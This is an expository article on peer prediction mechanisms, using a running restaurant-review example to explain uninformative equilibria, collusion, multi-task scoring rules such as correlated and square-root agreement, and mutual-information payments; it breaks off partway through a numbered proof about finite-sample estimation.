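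In an uninformative equilibrium, reports do not depend on signals. To look for one, take away the respondents' private information but keep the payments. What remains is a simpler game in which each respondent just chooses a report. Waggoner and Chen's first theorem states that a mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium exactly when this simpler game has an equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

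1. A respondent who ignores her signal chooses her report in the same way whatever she observed, perhaps by tossing a coin. A strategy in the simpler game is also just a way of choosing a report.
2. If the others ignore their signals, her own signal tells her nothing about what they will report. Since her payment depends only on the reports, each report has the same expected payment in both games.
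3. A best reply in one game is therefore a best reply in the other.

In 1951, John Nash published a proof that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. So every mechanism with finitely many possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. This includes mechanisms that ask for forecasts, if respondents must choose from a fixed list such as the whole percentages from 1 to 99. Waggoner and Chen knew of no published mechanism without an uninformative equilibrium.

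Under peer prediction with the quadratic rule, our two diners have three such equilibria. They can always say "good", which pays 0.955 each, or always say "bad", which pays 0.28. They can also each say "good" at random 72.5% of the time, which pays 0.57.

### The expert among uninformed peers

Waggoner and Chen's second theorem is about honesty. An *information structure* consists of the prior and a description of what each respondent can observe. If the payments depend only on the reports and not on the information structure, no mechanism makes honesty strictly best for every information structure. One bad case is enough to prove this. Suppose that Ana has eaten at the restaurant and her peers have not:

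1. Her peers have observed nothing, so they report the same thing, or choose at random with the same odds, whether Ana's meal was good or bad.
2. For each report Ana could make, her expected payment is therefore the same after a good meal as after a bad one.
3. If "good" is a best reply after a good meal, it is also a best reply after a bad one. She cannot be strictly better off saying "bad".

A flat fee gets around the theorem only because it makes honesty one of many equally good replies.

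Knowing the information structure would not help the principal in this case, since the three steps hold for any payments he might choose. The same difficulty arises, in a milder form, whenever one respondent can make distinctions that her peers cannot. A sommelier may know whether a bad wine is corked or oxidized, while the other diners only notice that it tastes bad. She expects the same reports from them whichever fault the wine has. The principal can therefore reward her for reporting that the wine is bad, but he would need another sommelier to reward her for naming the fault.

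Zhang and Chen worked out which information structures let the principal make honesty strictly best. Stochastic relevance is necessary, whether or not he knows the prior. If two signals lead a respondent to the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, each report has the same expected payment after either signal, as in Ana's case.

Their version of the condition is slightly weaker than the original, because it applies to all the peers jointly. Suppose two diners are each equally likely to enjoy their food. They always agree if they ordered the same dish, and agree half the time if they ordered different ones. A waiter who knows what they ordered learns nothing about either diner's opinion on its own, but he learns how likely they are to agree. The principal can therefore reward his honesty by comparing his report with both diners' reports.

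If the principal knows the prior, stochastic relevance is also sufficient. He can score each report as a forecast of all the other reports, as in peer prediction. If he doesn't know the prior, Zhang and Chen's mechanism works under a slightly more demanding condition, second-order stochastic relevance. They left open whether any mechanism could cover the remaining cases. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) extends the question to several tasks. It calls a problem *elicitable* if a single payment rule makes honesty strictly best under every distribution of signals that might be the true one.

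### Making the bad equilibria pay less

A bad equilibrium does less harm if it pays poorly. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), the main worry is that people who would have been honest without payment might start to misreport because a dishonest equilibrium pays more.

If there are two possible answers and a single peer, and the principal asks only for the answer, some dishonest equilibrium always pays more than honesty, as Jurca and Faltings (2014) explain in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*. For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, "good" must pay more than "bad" when the peer says "good", and less when the peer says "bad", so matching pays more whatever the peer says. Honest diners sometimes fail to match, so they earn less than a weighted average of the payments for matching on "good" and on "bad". The larger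 of these payments is at least as high as their average, and two diners can earn it every time by always giving the answer that earns it.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that peer prediction with two possible answers always has between seven and nine equilibria. Our diners' game has seven under the quadratic rule, and two of them pay more than the 0.70 that honesty earns. In one, the diners always say "good". In the other, they report good meals honestly but call 31% of their bad meals good, which earns them 0.76 each.

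Kong and colleagues first choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium except those in which everyone always gives the same answer. They then make those equilibria pay less by fining each respondent whenever all the others give the same answer. Her own answer does not affect this fine, so it does not change her best reply.

Honest groups are sometimes unanimous too. In a group of four honest diners, each has a 64% chance of being fined, compared with 11% in a group of twenty, so the method needs a large enough group. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, where the chance of a good experience is between 50% and 90%, 30 respondents are enough. The principal must also know the prior.

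### Grades of guarantee

Researchers have different names for guarantees of honesty, depending on how much better honesty must do than the alternatives. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes these guarantees as differing in how unique the high payoff is to honesty.

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Truthful | Honesty is an equilibrium. |
| Informed truthful | In addition, no other strategies pay more, and ignoring the signal pays strictly less. |
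| Strongly truthful | In addition, all other strategies pay strictly less, except for relabelings of the answers, which may pay the same. |
| Dominantly truthful | Honesty maximizes a respondent's expected payment whatever the others do. If the others are honest, it pays her strictly more than ignoring her signal. |

Peer prediction in its original form is only truthful. Shnayder and colleagues introduced informed truthfulness to address what they consider the two main practical concerns, that respondents should have a strict reason to do the work and no reason to misreport what they find. Informed truthfulness allows some misreports to earn as much as honest reports. For example, someone who labels the emotions in photographs might earn the same if she called every joyful face "happy".

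Dominant truthfulness is a different kind of guarantee, because it compares one respondent's options while the others' strategies stay fixed. The definition in the table comes from *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021). The definition needs its second sentence because a flat fee would satisfy the first.

### Swapping the labels

Strong truthfulness makes an exception for relabeling because a principal who has only the reports cannot detect it. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a truthful mechanism that does not use the prior cannot always pay honesty strictly more than every relabeling. With two answers, one can see this by comparing our restaurant with its mirror image, where good and bad meals trade places and 80% of meals are bad:

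1. Honest diners at our restaurant produce the same pattern of reports as diners at the mirror restaurant who swap "good" and "bad". The principal therefore pays both groups the same average amount, *A*.
2. In the same way, honest diners at the mirror restaurant earn the same average amount, *B*, as diners at our restaurant who swap the labels.
3. For honesty to pay more than swapping at our restaurant, *A* must be larger than *B*. At the mirror restaurant, *B* must be larger than *A*. No mechanism can satisfy both conditions.

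The same is true of mechanisms that ask for forecasts, such as the Bayesian truth serum.

The principal can tell the two cases apart if he knows from elsewhere that most meals are good. Peer prediction uses this prior knowledge, and two diners who swap the labels under the quadratic rule earn only about 0.30 each, less than half of what they would earn by being honest. But the prior doesn't help if it is the same for both answers. If the restaurant were equally likely to serve 90% good meals or 90% bad ones, swapping the labels would leave the prior unchanged. Kong and colleagues exclude such priors when they make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

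### What coalitions can do

If all diners always say "good", nobody has to enforce the agreement, because no one gains by breaking it. A coalition has more options if its members can share their rewards, exchange information or take different roles. Jurca and Faltings analyze these possibilities for questions with two possible answers and a known prior.

The worst case for the principal is a coalition of all respondents who can pay one another. They can choose whichever reports earn the most money and divide it, so the principal cannot make honesty more attractive.

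If the diners tell each other after the meal what they will report, they also lose the incentive to be honest, even if they cannot share money. Once a diner knows what the others will report, she can learn nothing more about their reports from her own meal. Each answer then pays her the same whether she ate well or badly, so she is in the same position as Ana.

If respondents must make their plans before they eat, honesty can be a strict equilibrium, but it is never the only equilibrium. Suppose the payments depend on how many of the others say "good". Honesty can be a strict equilibrium only if, for some number *n* of "good" reports from the others, "good" pays more than "bad". Now suppose *n* + 1 respondents always say "good" and the rest always say "bad". Nobody who says "good" wants to switch. If someone who says "bad" would gain by switching, she switches. The others who say "good" now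 face the same number of "good" reports that made her switch, so they still don't want to change. This continues until nobody wants to switch or everyone says "good". Either way, the result is an equilibrium in which the reports don't depend on the meals.

Such an equilibrium may not attract anyone. The earlier rule for four diners pays a dollar for "good" if exactly two of the three peers say "good", and two dollars for "bad" if exactly one of them does. If one diner always says "good" and the other three always say "bad", the three earn two dollars each and the fourth earns nothing. She would have earned 31 cents on average if all four had been honest, so she has no reason to take part unless the others compensate her. Jurca and Faltings add a tiny payment for unanimous answers. The fourth diner then prefers to say "bad" as well, which leaves all four with almost nothing. Jurca and Faltings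 prove that with four respondents and suitable payments of this form, the only equilibria that do not involve chance are honesty, always saying "good" and always saying "bad", and that the last two pay next to nothing.

Jurca and Faltings leave out random strategies because they think people are unlikely to use anything so complicated. But under the rule for four diners, each could roll a die and say "good" on any number from one to four. This is an equilibrium, and it pays 44 cents, more than honesty does, even though the answers don't depend on the food. The equilibrium is fragile, though, because if the others say "good" slightly more than two-thirds of the time, each diner does best to always say "good", and once they all do, they earn nothing.

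### What it costs to resist them

A principal who ignores collusion can pay much less. Jurca and Faltings show that the cheapest way to make honesty an equilibrium is to pay for a report only when all the other reports agree with it. To make each of four diners lose ten cents on average by lying, the principal would pay each 19 cents for a unanimous "good" and $1.26 for a unanimous "bad". An honest diner would then cost only 14 cents on average. But if all four agree to say "bad" regardless of what they thought of the meal, each collects $1.26.

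The principal can do more if some respondents are sure to stay honest. He might then try to make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders report. Jurca and Faltings prove that this is impossible when more than half of the respondents collude, because the other colluders can submit enough reports to offset the honest ones. They also calculated the cheapest payments for 5,000 randomly generated problems with 5 to 25 respondents. For more than 95% of the problems, they found payments that resisted a coalition of half the respondents. Resisting coalitions of up to a third of the respondents cost almost nothing extra on average, but beyond that the cost rose exponentially.

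One person with several accounts is a coalition that pools its money and information. A single honest report from someone else is still enough to make honesty the most profitable choice. The principal can treat the number of "good" reports from that person's accounts as a forecast of the outside report, and set the payments so that the accounts together earn a proper score for that forecast. The person then does best to report the true number of good experiences, though it doesn't matter which account reports which. The cost again rises exponentially once one person controls more than half of the reports.

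Jurca and Faltings assume that the principal knows how many accounts the person controls and that each account has its own experience to report. The second assumption fits a regular customer better than someone who eats at the restaurant once and posts five reviews. They acknowledge that payments designed for a large coalition may fail against a smaller one, which has seen less, but expect this to matter little in practice.

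### Which remedies help?

Random matching, as in the ESP game, does not stop strangers from following the same public advice, which Jurca and Faltings note could spread through a popular blog. Suppose the advice to our diners is always to say "good". Under peer prediction with the quadratic rule, honesty remains a diner's best reply as long as fewer than 31% of their potential peers follow the advice and the rest are honest. Above that share, a diner who ate badly does better to say "good" too, so the practice can spread without further planning.

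Adding trusted respondents can break up such a pool, but their effect depends on how the principal uses them. If all the ordinary diners always say "good" and a diner might be scored against either kind of peer, she should report a bad meal only if the chance that her peer is trusted is above 69%. The principal needs far fewer trusted diners if he pays only for comparisons with them. He could compare one report in a hundred with a trusted diner's and multiply the payment by 100. A diner's pay then depends only on trusted diners' reports, so honesty is her best strategy whatever the other ordinary diners do. With Jurca and Faltings's payments for four respondents, the principal doesn't even have to know which respondent can be trusted. If one of the four is sure to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium without random strategies for the other three.

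Hiding the statistics makes it harder for a group to find the lie that pays most. According to Faltings, uninformative strategies earn zero on average in the later version of the peer truth serum that keeps the distribution private. This result also depends on comparisons across several tasks. Secrecy alone would not be enough, because diners who know that most meals are good can guess that "bad" is rare.

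The simplest remedy is to make honesty the obvious choice by asking for it and explaining that it is an equilibrium. Kong and colleagues point out that in one experiment where peer prediction made people less honest than a flat fee did, participants learned what each combination of reports would pay but not that honesty was an equilibrium. Whether an explanation is enough may depend on what other strategies pay. Shnayder and colleagues cite simulations in which better-paid strategies gradually spread through a population. Honesty was much more stable in these simulations when the mechanism also made it the best-paid strategy.

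## How do several tasks make uninformative answers worthless?

When two diners both say "good" about one restaurant, the principal cannot tell whether they liked the food or had agreed on the answer. If they rate several restaurants, he can check whether their answers match more often for the same restaurant than for different ones. Honest diners' answers do, but the answers of diners who always say "good" match equally often in both cases. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, based payments on this difference. Theirs was the first *multi-task mechanism*, which computes payments from reports on several similar questions.

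### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate two restaurants and have only one of them in common. In the simplest version of the mechanism, Ana

- gains a dollar if she and Ben give the same report on the shared restaurant
- loses a dollar if her report on her other restaurant is the same as Ben's report on his.

Each restaurant is well run with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Honest diners agree about the shared restaurant with probability 0.76. Their reports about different restaurants are independent, so they match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Honest diners earn 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 on average. If both always say "good", they earn 1 − 1 = 0. If both say "good" at random 80% of the time, they earn 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 on average. Ana also earns zero on average if only one of them ignores the food, because their reports then match as often for different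 restaurants as for the shared one.

Ana doesn't know which of her restaurants is the shared one, so each report is equally likely to be the one that can earn her the dollar or the one that can cost her it. Suppose she ate badly and Ben is honest. If she says "bad", she matches Ben with probability 0.40 if he is rating the same restaurant and 0.20 if he is rating another, so she gains 0.20. If she says "good", the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.80, so she loses 0.20. After a good meal, "good" gains her 0.05 and "bad" loses her 0.05. As under the peer truth serum, she should say "good" only if she thinks the chance of Ben saying it about the same restaurant is above 0.80. The principal doesn't need to know that figure, because Ben's report on the other restaurant is used instead.

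Dasgupta and Ghosh require every report to count equally often in both comparisons. If Ana knew that one report would count only toward the gain, she would have the same incentive as under output agreement and would call a bad meal good. They also require that a respondent be unable to identify tasks on which her peers are likely to be less accurate, since she might skip the work on those tasks.

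The model assumes that each task has a true answer that nobody can check. If a share *h* of the tasks are of high quality and both raters judge each task correctly with probability *p*, an honest rater earns 2(2*p* − 1)²*h*(1 − *h*) per task. With *h* = 0.5, raters who are right 90% of the time earn 0.32 and those who are right 70% of the time earn 0.08. But if 95% of the tasks are of high quality, the more accurate raters earn only 0.06, so a principal looking for rare faults must scale up the payments more.

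Trusted respondents also have more influence here than under peer prediction, where a diner among people who always say "good" needed a 69% chance of facing a trusted peer before she would report a bad meal. Here honesty earns more than ignoring the food with any chance of facing a trusted peer, because any report compared with a lazy peer's earns zero on average. The principal doesn't need to know which respondents he can trust. However, with a 1% chance of a trusted peer, honesty earns only 0.0008, so he must scale up the payments if attention takes effort.

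### When near matches should count

When a question has more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can reward a lie. In the earlier example with three kinds of meal, well-run restaurants serve 90% good meals and 10% poor ones, while badly run restaurants serve 60% good, 30% poor and 10% awful. A diner who had an awful meal knows the restaurant is badly run, and that another diner there is three times as likely to have had a poor meal as an awful one.

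Shnayder and colleagues describe such patterns with the *Delta matrix*, the probability of each pair of signals on the same task minus its probability on two different tasks:

Δ(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)

For our original two-answer restaurant, this is 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 when both diners ate well, 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 when both ate badly, and 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 when their meals differed. With three answers, it is:

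| | Peer: good | Peer: poor | Peer: awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0144 | −0.0096 | −0.0048 |
| Poor | −0.0096 | 0.0064 | 0.0032 |
| Awful | −0.0048 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

If only exact matches count, honest diners earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.0224. If both call awful meals "poor", the two entries of 0.0032 also count as matches, and they earn 0.0288. Honesty is also not an equilibrium, because a diner who had an awful meal would earn more by saying "poor" when the other diner is honest.

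Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* mechanism treats two reports as matching whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If Ana and Ben report *a* and *b* on the shared task, and *a*′ and *b*′ on two different tasks, each earns

*S*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*a*′, *b*′)

No pair of strategies earns more than honesty. The proof is short:

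1. Suppose Ana reports *F*(*i*) after signal *i*, and Ben reports *G*(*j*) after signal *j*. These signals occur together with probability *P*(*i*, *j*) on the shared task and *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) on different tasks, so the expected payment is Σ Δ(*i*, *j*) *S*(*F*(*i*), *G*(*j*)).
2. Since *S* is always 0 or 1, this sum includes some entries of the Delta matrix and leaves out the others.
3. No selection of entries can add up to more than all the positive ones, and honesty selects exactly those.

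Choosing reports at random only averages over such strategies, so it cannot do better either. If Ana always gives the same report, *S* depends only on Ben's signal. The sum then includes or leaves out whole columns of the matrix. Each column adds up to zero, so she earns nothing.

In our example, honest diners now earn 0.0288. But the mechanism treats "poor" and "awful" as the same report, so a diner who confuses them loses nothing. No strategy earns more than honesty, but some earn as much. This problem need not arise with grades from one to five, where peers often give adjacent grades to the same essay. A student who gives a two to an essay she thinks deserves a one would also match peers who give it a three. Such peers are rarer on that essay than on others, so she would expect to earn less than if she were honest. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no mechanism of this type that uses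 only the signs of the Delta matrix can make honesty strictly best in more cases.

They also examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. Exact matching makes honesty strictly better than every strategy except relabeling only if each signal makes all the others less likely. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement gave the stronger guarantee, apart from some unusual relabelings, on roughly half of all the questions. These figures assume that the students, who were not paid for grading, graded honestly.

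A principal who doesn't know the signs can split the tasks into two halves, estimate the signs from the reports on each half, and use those estimates to score the other half. Respondents could try to distort the estimates, but step 2 works for any table of zeros and ones, so even if they chose the table themselves, they could not earn more than they would by being honest under the true one.

Respondents can differ, as long as the signs are the same for every pair. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, by Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, extends the mechanism to people who differ more widely in taste and reliability, so the principal must also estimate each respondent's type. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) deals with tasks that differ in known ways, as when one restaurant is famous and the rest are not. The principal calculates a separate Delta matrix for each shared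 task, and the part subtracted is based on the average frequencies of answers on the other tasks.

### Paying more for rarer matches

The peer truth serum also has a multi-task version, in which a match on *x* still pays 1/*R*(*x*) − 1 and a mismatch still costs 1, but *R*(*x*) is now the share of *x* among the reports on other tasks. Honest diners earn 0.68/0.80 + 0.08/0.20 − 1 = 0.25 on average. In the single-question version, two diners who always said "bad" could collect 4 each on this scale. If everyone says "bad" across many restaurants, the share of "bad" becomes 1 and they earn nothing. Each respondent needs to answer only one question, but the principal needs many reports in total. The self-predicting condition must also hold, and it fails in the example with awful meals.

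Kamble and colleagues proposed *square-root agreement*, which, as Faltings describes it, instead divides the reward for a match on *x* by the square root of the probability that two reports on the same task are both *x*. The principal estimates this probability from many tasks. For honest diners, a match on "good" pays 1/√0.68 = 1.21 and a match on "bad" pays 1/√0.08 = 3.54, so they earn √0.68 + √0.08 = 1.11 on average. Diners who always give the same answer, or all guess with the same odds, earn exactly 1 on average.

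Under this rule, a diner with signal *x* prefers to report *x* rather than *y* if *P*(*x*, *x*)*P*(*y*, *y*) is larger than *P*(*x*, *y*)². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this inequality holds whenever signals are conditionally independent and have the same odds for everyone, unless the two answers always occur in the same proportion. It holds even in the example with awful meals, where a diner who had a poor meal expects 1.15 for saying "poor", 0.96 for "awful" and 0.91 for "good".

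Both rules must calculate frequencies from the actual reports, even if the principal already knows the true frequencies. If he fixed the payment for matching on "bad" at 3.54, everyone could collect it by always saying "bad". Correlated agreement does not have this weakness, and it needs only two respondents and three tasks when the principal knows the signs.

| | Honest diners earn | Condition on signals | Tasks |
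|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.08 | Each signal makes all others less likely | Two or more per respondent |
| Correlated agreement | 0.08 | Known signs of the Delta matrix | Two or more per respondent; many in total if the signs are unknown |
| Multi-task peer truth serum | 0.25 | Self-predicting | One per respondent, many in total |
| Square-root agreement, minus 1 | 0.11 | *P*(*x*, *x*)*P*(*y*, *y*) > *P*(*x*, *y*)² | Many in total |

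If all diners always say "good", they earn zero under every rule. The principal can scale any of the payments, so larger amounts alone do not mean stronger incentives.

### Answers that depend on other answers

These calculations assume that each diner uses the same strategy for every restaurant. Faltings thinks this may be true of sensor data but not of reviews by people. How much the assumption matters depends on whether respondents choose their strategies before or after seeing their signals.

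Suppose Ana and Ben decide in advance to say "good" about odd-numbered restaurants on a list and "bad" about even-numbered ones. Their answers always match on a shared restaurant and match about half the time on different ones, so they earn about 0.50 without tasting anything. The principal can prevent this by shuffling the list separately for each of them. Shnayder and colleagues prove that any plan that varies from task to task then earns the same as its average. Here the average is a coin toss, which earns zero. But if the diners can see the restaurants' names, they could base their answers on alphabetical order instead.

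A respondent who sees all her signals before reporting any of them is harder to deal with. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, point out that people naturally behave this way. People taking multiple-choice tests avoid giving the same letter many times in a row, and graders compare each assignment with the others. Zhang and Schoenebeck searched by computer for cases where such behavior defeats correlated agreement, and found some with three possible answers.

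The example with awful meals is another such case. Suppose Ana and Ben both ate at the same two restaurants, and Ana had a poor meal at one and an awful meal at the other. The principal picks one restaurant at random, rewards Ana if her report on it matches Ben's report on the same restaurant, and penalizes her if it matches his report on the other. She expects to earn zero if she is honest and 0.17 if she calls the poor meal "good". The lie earns more because Ben is more likely to have eaten well where her meal was poor than where it was awful, even though he is less likely to have eaten well there than at an average restaurant.

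Zhang and Schoenebeck solve this by choosing the second restaurant from those that only Ben rated. Ana then learns nothing about it from her other meals, so she has no reason to let them influence her report. The same change makes honesty an equilibrium in any truthful mechanism that compares reports on shared and different tasks, even when raters can use task-dependent strategies. It also means Ana needs to rate only one restaurant.

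A pair of respondents could still gain if Ben's two reports depend on each other. Zhang and Schoenebeck's *matching agreement* mechanism closes this gap. Let *i* be Ana's report on the shared task, *j* Ben's report on it, and *k* Ben's report on the other task. The principal computes

Γ(*i*, *j*, *k*) = *P*(*i*, *j*)*P*(*k*) − *P*(*i*, *k*)*P*(*j*)

and pays Ana 1 if this is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. In effect, he tests whether her report fits Ben's report on the same restaurant better than it fits his report on the other. For our two-answer diners, she gains a dollar if Ben's two reports differ and hers matches the one on the shared restaurant, and loses a dollar if hers matches the other one. Honesty again earns 0.08.

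Swapping Ben's signals on the two tasks reverses the sign of Γ, and swapping his reports reverses the payment. The expected payment is therefore half the sum of Γ over all combinations of true signals, with each Γ multiplied by 1, −1 or 0 depending on the reports. Honest reports multiply every positive Γ by 1 and every negative Γ by −1, which gives the highest possible total. This holds whatever the respondents observed on their other tasks, so no strategy that depends on those tasks can earn more than honesty.

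### Respondents who learn from their payments

An equilibrium describes people who already know how to play, but respondents may try different strategies and repeat those that earn money. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) model two respondents who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions under correlated agreement. In each round, Ana gains a dollar if her report matches Ben's, and loses a dollar if it matches his report from the round before. She tracks how much she would have earned in total by answering honestly, giving the opposite answer, always saying "yes" or always saying "no". The further ahead a strategy is, the more likely she is to choose it.

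The totals for always saying "yes" and always saying "no" stay between −1 and 1, because the loss in the next round cancels the gain from each of Ben's reports. If one respondent is honest while the other swaps, both lose money on average and eventually change. If both are honest, each adds to the other's total for honesty, which makes them more likely to stay honest. If both swap, each adds to the other's total for swapping, which makes them more likely to keep swapping. Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the respondents will settle on either both being honest or both swapping.

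The current version of the theorem requires the chance of choosing a trailing option to fall fast enough as the lead grows. This condition was added after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the original. Without it, the chance of choosing the leading option still approaches 1, but respondents might never stop occasionally choosing another. The theorem also requires both kinds of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. Our diners do not meet this requirement, since both eat badly with probability 0.08, while only the first does with probability 0.12. Ana must also see Ben's reports to work out what her other options would have earned.

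The weaker assumption that learners have *no regret* is not enough. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed strategy would have earned her noticeably more per round than the strategies she used. Feng and colleagues prove that for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, two respondents can follow a pre-planned series of reports, ignoring the questions, and still have no regret. Their simulations add little evidence for the theorem, because a coding error produced signals that violate its assumptions.

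### When a higher average is not enough

All these results concern a respondent's average payment. A worker who receives a bonus only above a certain score, or a student who cares only about her letter grade, may prefer a strategy with a lower average but a better chance of a high score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore require mechanisms to give an honest respondent at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would, assuming that her peer is honest. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers higher scores, however much they value each increase.

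The peer truth serum fails this test. It pays our diners most for matching on "bad", which happens with probability 0.08 if both are honest. If Ana always says "bad", her chance of that payment rises to 0.20. Correlated agreement can fail too. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same two restaurants, the principal uses each once as the shared task, and Ana wins a bonus only for the highest possible score. If she is honest, she wins it with probability 0.11. If she always gives the two restaurants different ratings, her average score doesn't change, but her chance of the bonus rises to 0.20.

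One remedy is to turn each score into a lottery ticket for a single prize, as Miller and colleagues suggested for people who dislike risk. The chance of winning then depends only on the average score. But the lottery adds noise, so the final result is a less reliable measure of how carefully someone worked. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a mechanism's *sensitivity*, which is how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. To recover some of the lost sensitivity, they divide the questions into groups, hold a separate lottery for each group and average the results.

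They also propose *enforced agreement* for questions with two answers. The principal decides in advance how many reports of each answer he will count. If a respondent gives one answer too often, he changes the excess reports, chosen at random, to the other answer before comparing her reports with her peer's. Suppose Ana has eight good meals and two bad ones at ten restaurants, and the principal allows eight "good" reports. If she is honest, she can expect to match an honest peer 7.6 times. Under plain output agreement, she could expect 8 matches by always saying "good". Under enforced agreement, the principal would change two of those reports at random, and she could expect only 6.8 matches.

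In most of the two-answer settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, enforced agreement was more sensitive than the other mechanisms that meet their standard, even when the principal required equal numbers of both answers. With more than two answers, enforced agreement no longer meets the standard, and the peer truth serum with separate lotteries was the most sensitive.

### Rankings instead of ratings

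A diner who must choose between "good" and "bad" usually knows more than her answer conveys. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) argue that it is unrealistic to assume there are only as many possible signals as answers. They model respondents who observe a number and give one answer if it is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Each respondent's strategy therefore includes the choice of threshold.

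Asking for a ranking removes the need for a threshold. Yu and three co-authors proposed paying respondents for the share of pairs that they and a peer put in the same order. The *Kendall tau distance* is the number of pairs they put in the opposite order. If Ana ranks three restaurants A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, the distance is one, and they agree on two of the three pairs.

This is output agreement again, but here it does not favor a popular answer, because A and B are equally likely to be the better restaurant before anyone eats. Ana's experience therefore makes the order she observed the more likely one for Ben as well. In the Mallows model, for example, the probability that a respondent observes a given ranking is proportional to exp(−*d*/*η*), where *d* is the ranking's distance from the true ranking and *η* measures how unreliable the respondent is. With two restaurants and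 *η* = 1, a diner observes the true order with probability 0.73. Two honest diners therefore agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61, while a diner who reversed her ranking would agree with an honest peer with probability 0.39.

Yu and co-authors prove that honest reporting meets the stochastic dominance standard if the items are interchangeable beforehand, renaming them doesn't affect how anyone perceives them, and each respondent is more likely to observe any two items in their true order than in reverse. Some respondents can be more reliable than others, and the principal can ask for a full ranking, a list of favorites or a ranking of only some items. In tests on simulated rankings and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, the payments were more sensitive to report quality than the payments from the other mechanisms tested.

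The first condition excludes many familiar choices. If A is a famous restaurant and B is not, a diner who preferred B may still expect most others to prefer A, which gives her the same reason to hide her opinion as under ordinary output agreement. Respondents could also agree on every pair by ranking the restaurants alphabetically. The proof that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium rules this out by assuming that respondents cannot coordinate on names, numbers or positions in a list.

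## How strong can the guarantee be, and how many tasks does it need?

Under correlated agreement, Ana's best strategy depends on Ben's. If he swaps "good" and "bad", she loses 8 cents on average by being honest and gains 8 cents by swapping too. Under a dominantly truthful mechanism, honesty is her best choice whatever Ben does. Kong and Schoenebeck found a general way to achieve this, but their mechanisms fully guarantee it only with an unlimited number of tasks.

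### Paying for information

Their idea is to pay each respondent the *mutual information* between her reports and a peer's. In Shannon's original version, this is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) ln[*P*(*x*, *y*)/(*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

The formula compares how often two reports occur together on the same task with how often they occur together on different tasks. For our honest diners, it gives 0.68 ln(0.68/0.64) + 2 × 0.12 ln(0.12/0.16) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.028. If either diner ignores the food, every ratio is 1 and both earn zero.

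Honesty is a dominant strategy because of the data-processing inequality. If Ana lies, her report is an altered version of her signal, so it cannot contain more information about Ben's reports than the signal does, however he chose them. If Ben swaps the labels, she still earns 0.028 by being honest. Her lies cannot raise Ben's expected payment either.

Any measure will do if it is zero for independent reports and cannot rise when someone alters a signal. Kong and Schoenebeck build a family of such measures from convex functions *f* with *f*(1) = 0:

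Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) *f*(*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*)/*P*(*x*, *y*))

Choosing *f*(*t*) = −ln *t* gives Shannon's measure. Choosing *f*(*t*) = |*t* − 1| gives the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Delta matrix. For our diners, that sum is 0.16, twice what they earn under correlated agreement.

Several earlier mechanisms also pay for information when everyone is honest. Under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, honest diners score −0.473 on average, compared with −0.500 for someone who knew only the prior. The difference is the mutual information, 0.028. The average information score in the Bayesian truth serum is a conditional version of the same measure. But peer prediction calculates its forecasts from a fixed prior, so its payments stop measuring information when diners misreport.

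Kong and Schoenebeck also consider respondents who must work to learn their signals. For many of these measures, working on only some of the tasks earns no more than a weighted average of the rewards for working on all of them and for working on none. Ana therefore does best to work on all the tasks if she expects enough of her peers to be careful and honest, and on none if she expects too few, as when nobody else works.

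### Why Shannon's measure needs endless tasks

The principal sees only reports, so he has to estimate the information from them. The guarantee carries over exactly if his estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its expected value equals the true measure.

The obvious estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same two restaurants. The estimate is then ln 2 = 0.69 if they both give one "good" and one "bad", and zero otherwise. Honest diners both give one of each with probability 0.14, and earn 0.095 on average. Diners who toss fair coins do so with probability 0.25 and earn 0.17 on average, so they earn more than honest diners.

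More tasks reduce this bias, but no estimate from a fixed number of tasks removes it. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, gives the reason:

1. A payment rule for *T* tasks assigns an amount to every possible series of report pairs.
2. The probability of each series is a product of *T* entries from the table of joint probabilities.
3. The expected payment is therefore a polynomial in those entries, of degree at most *T*.

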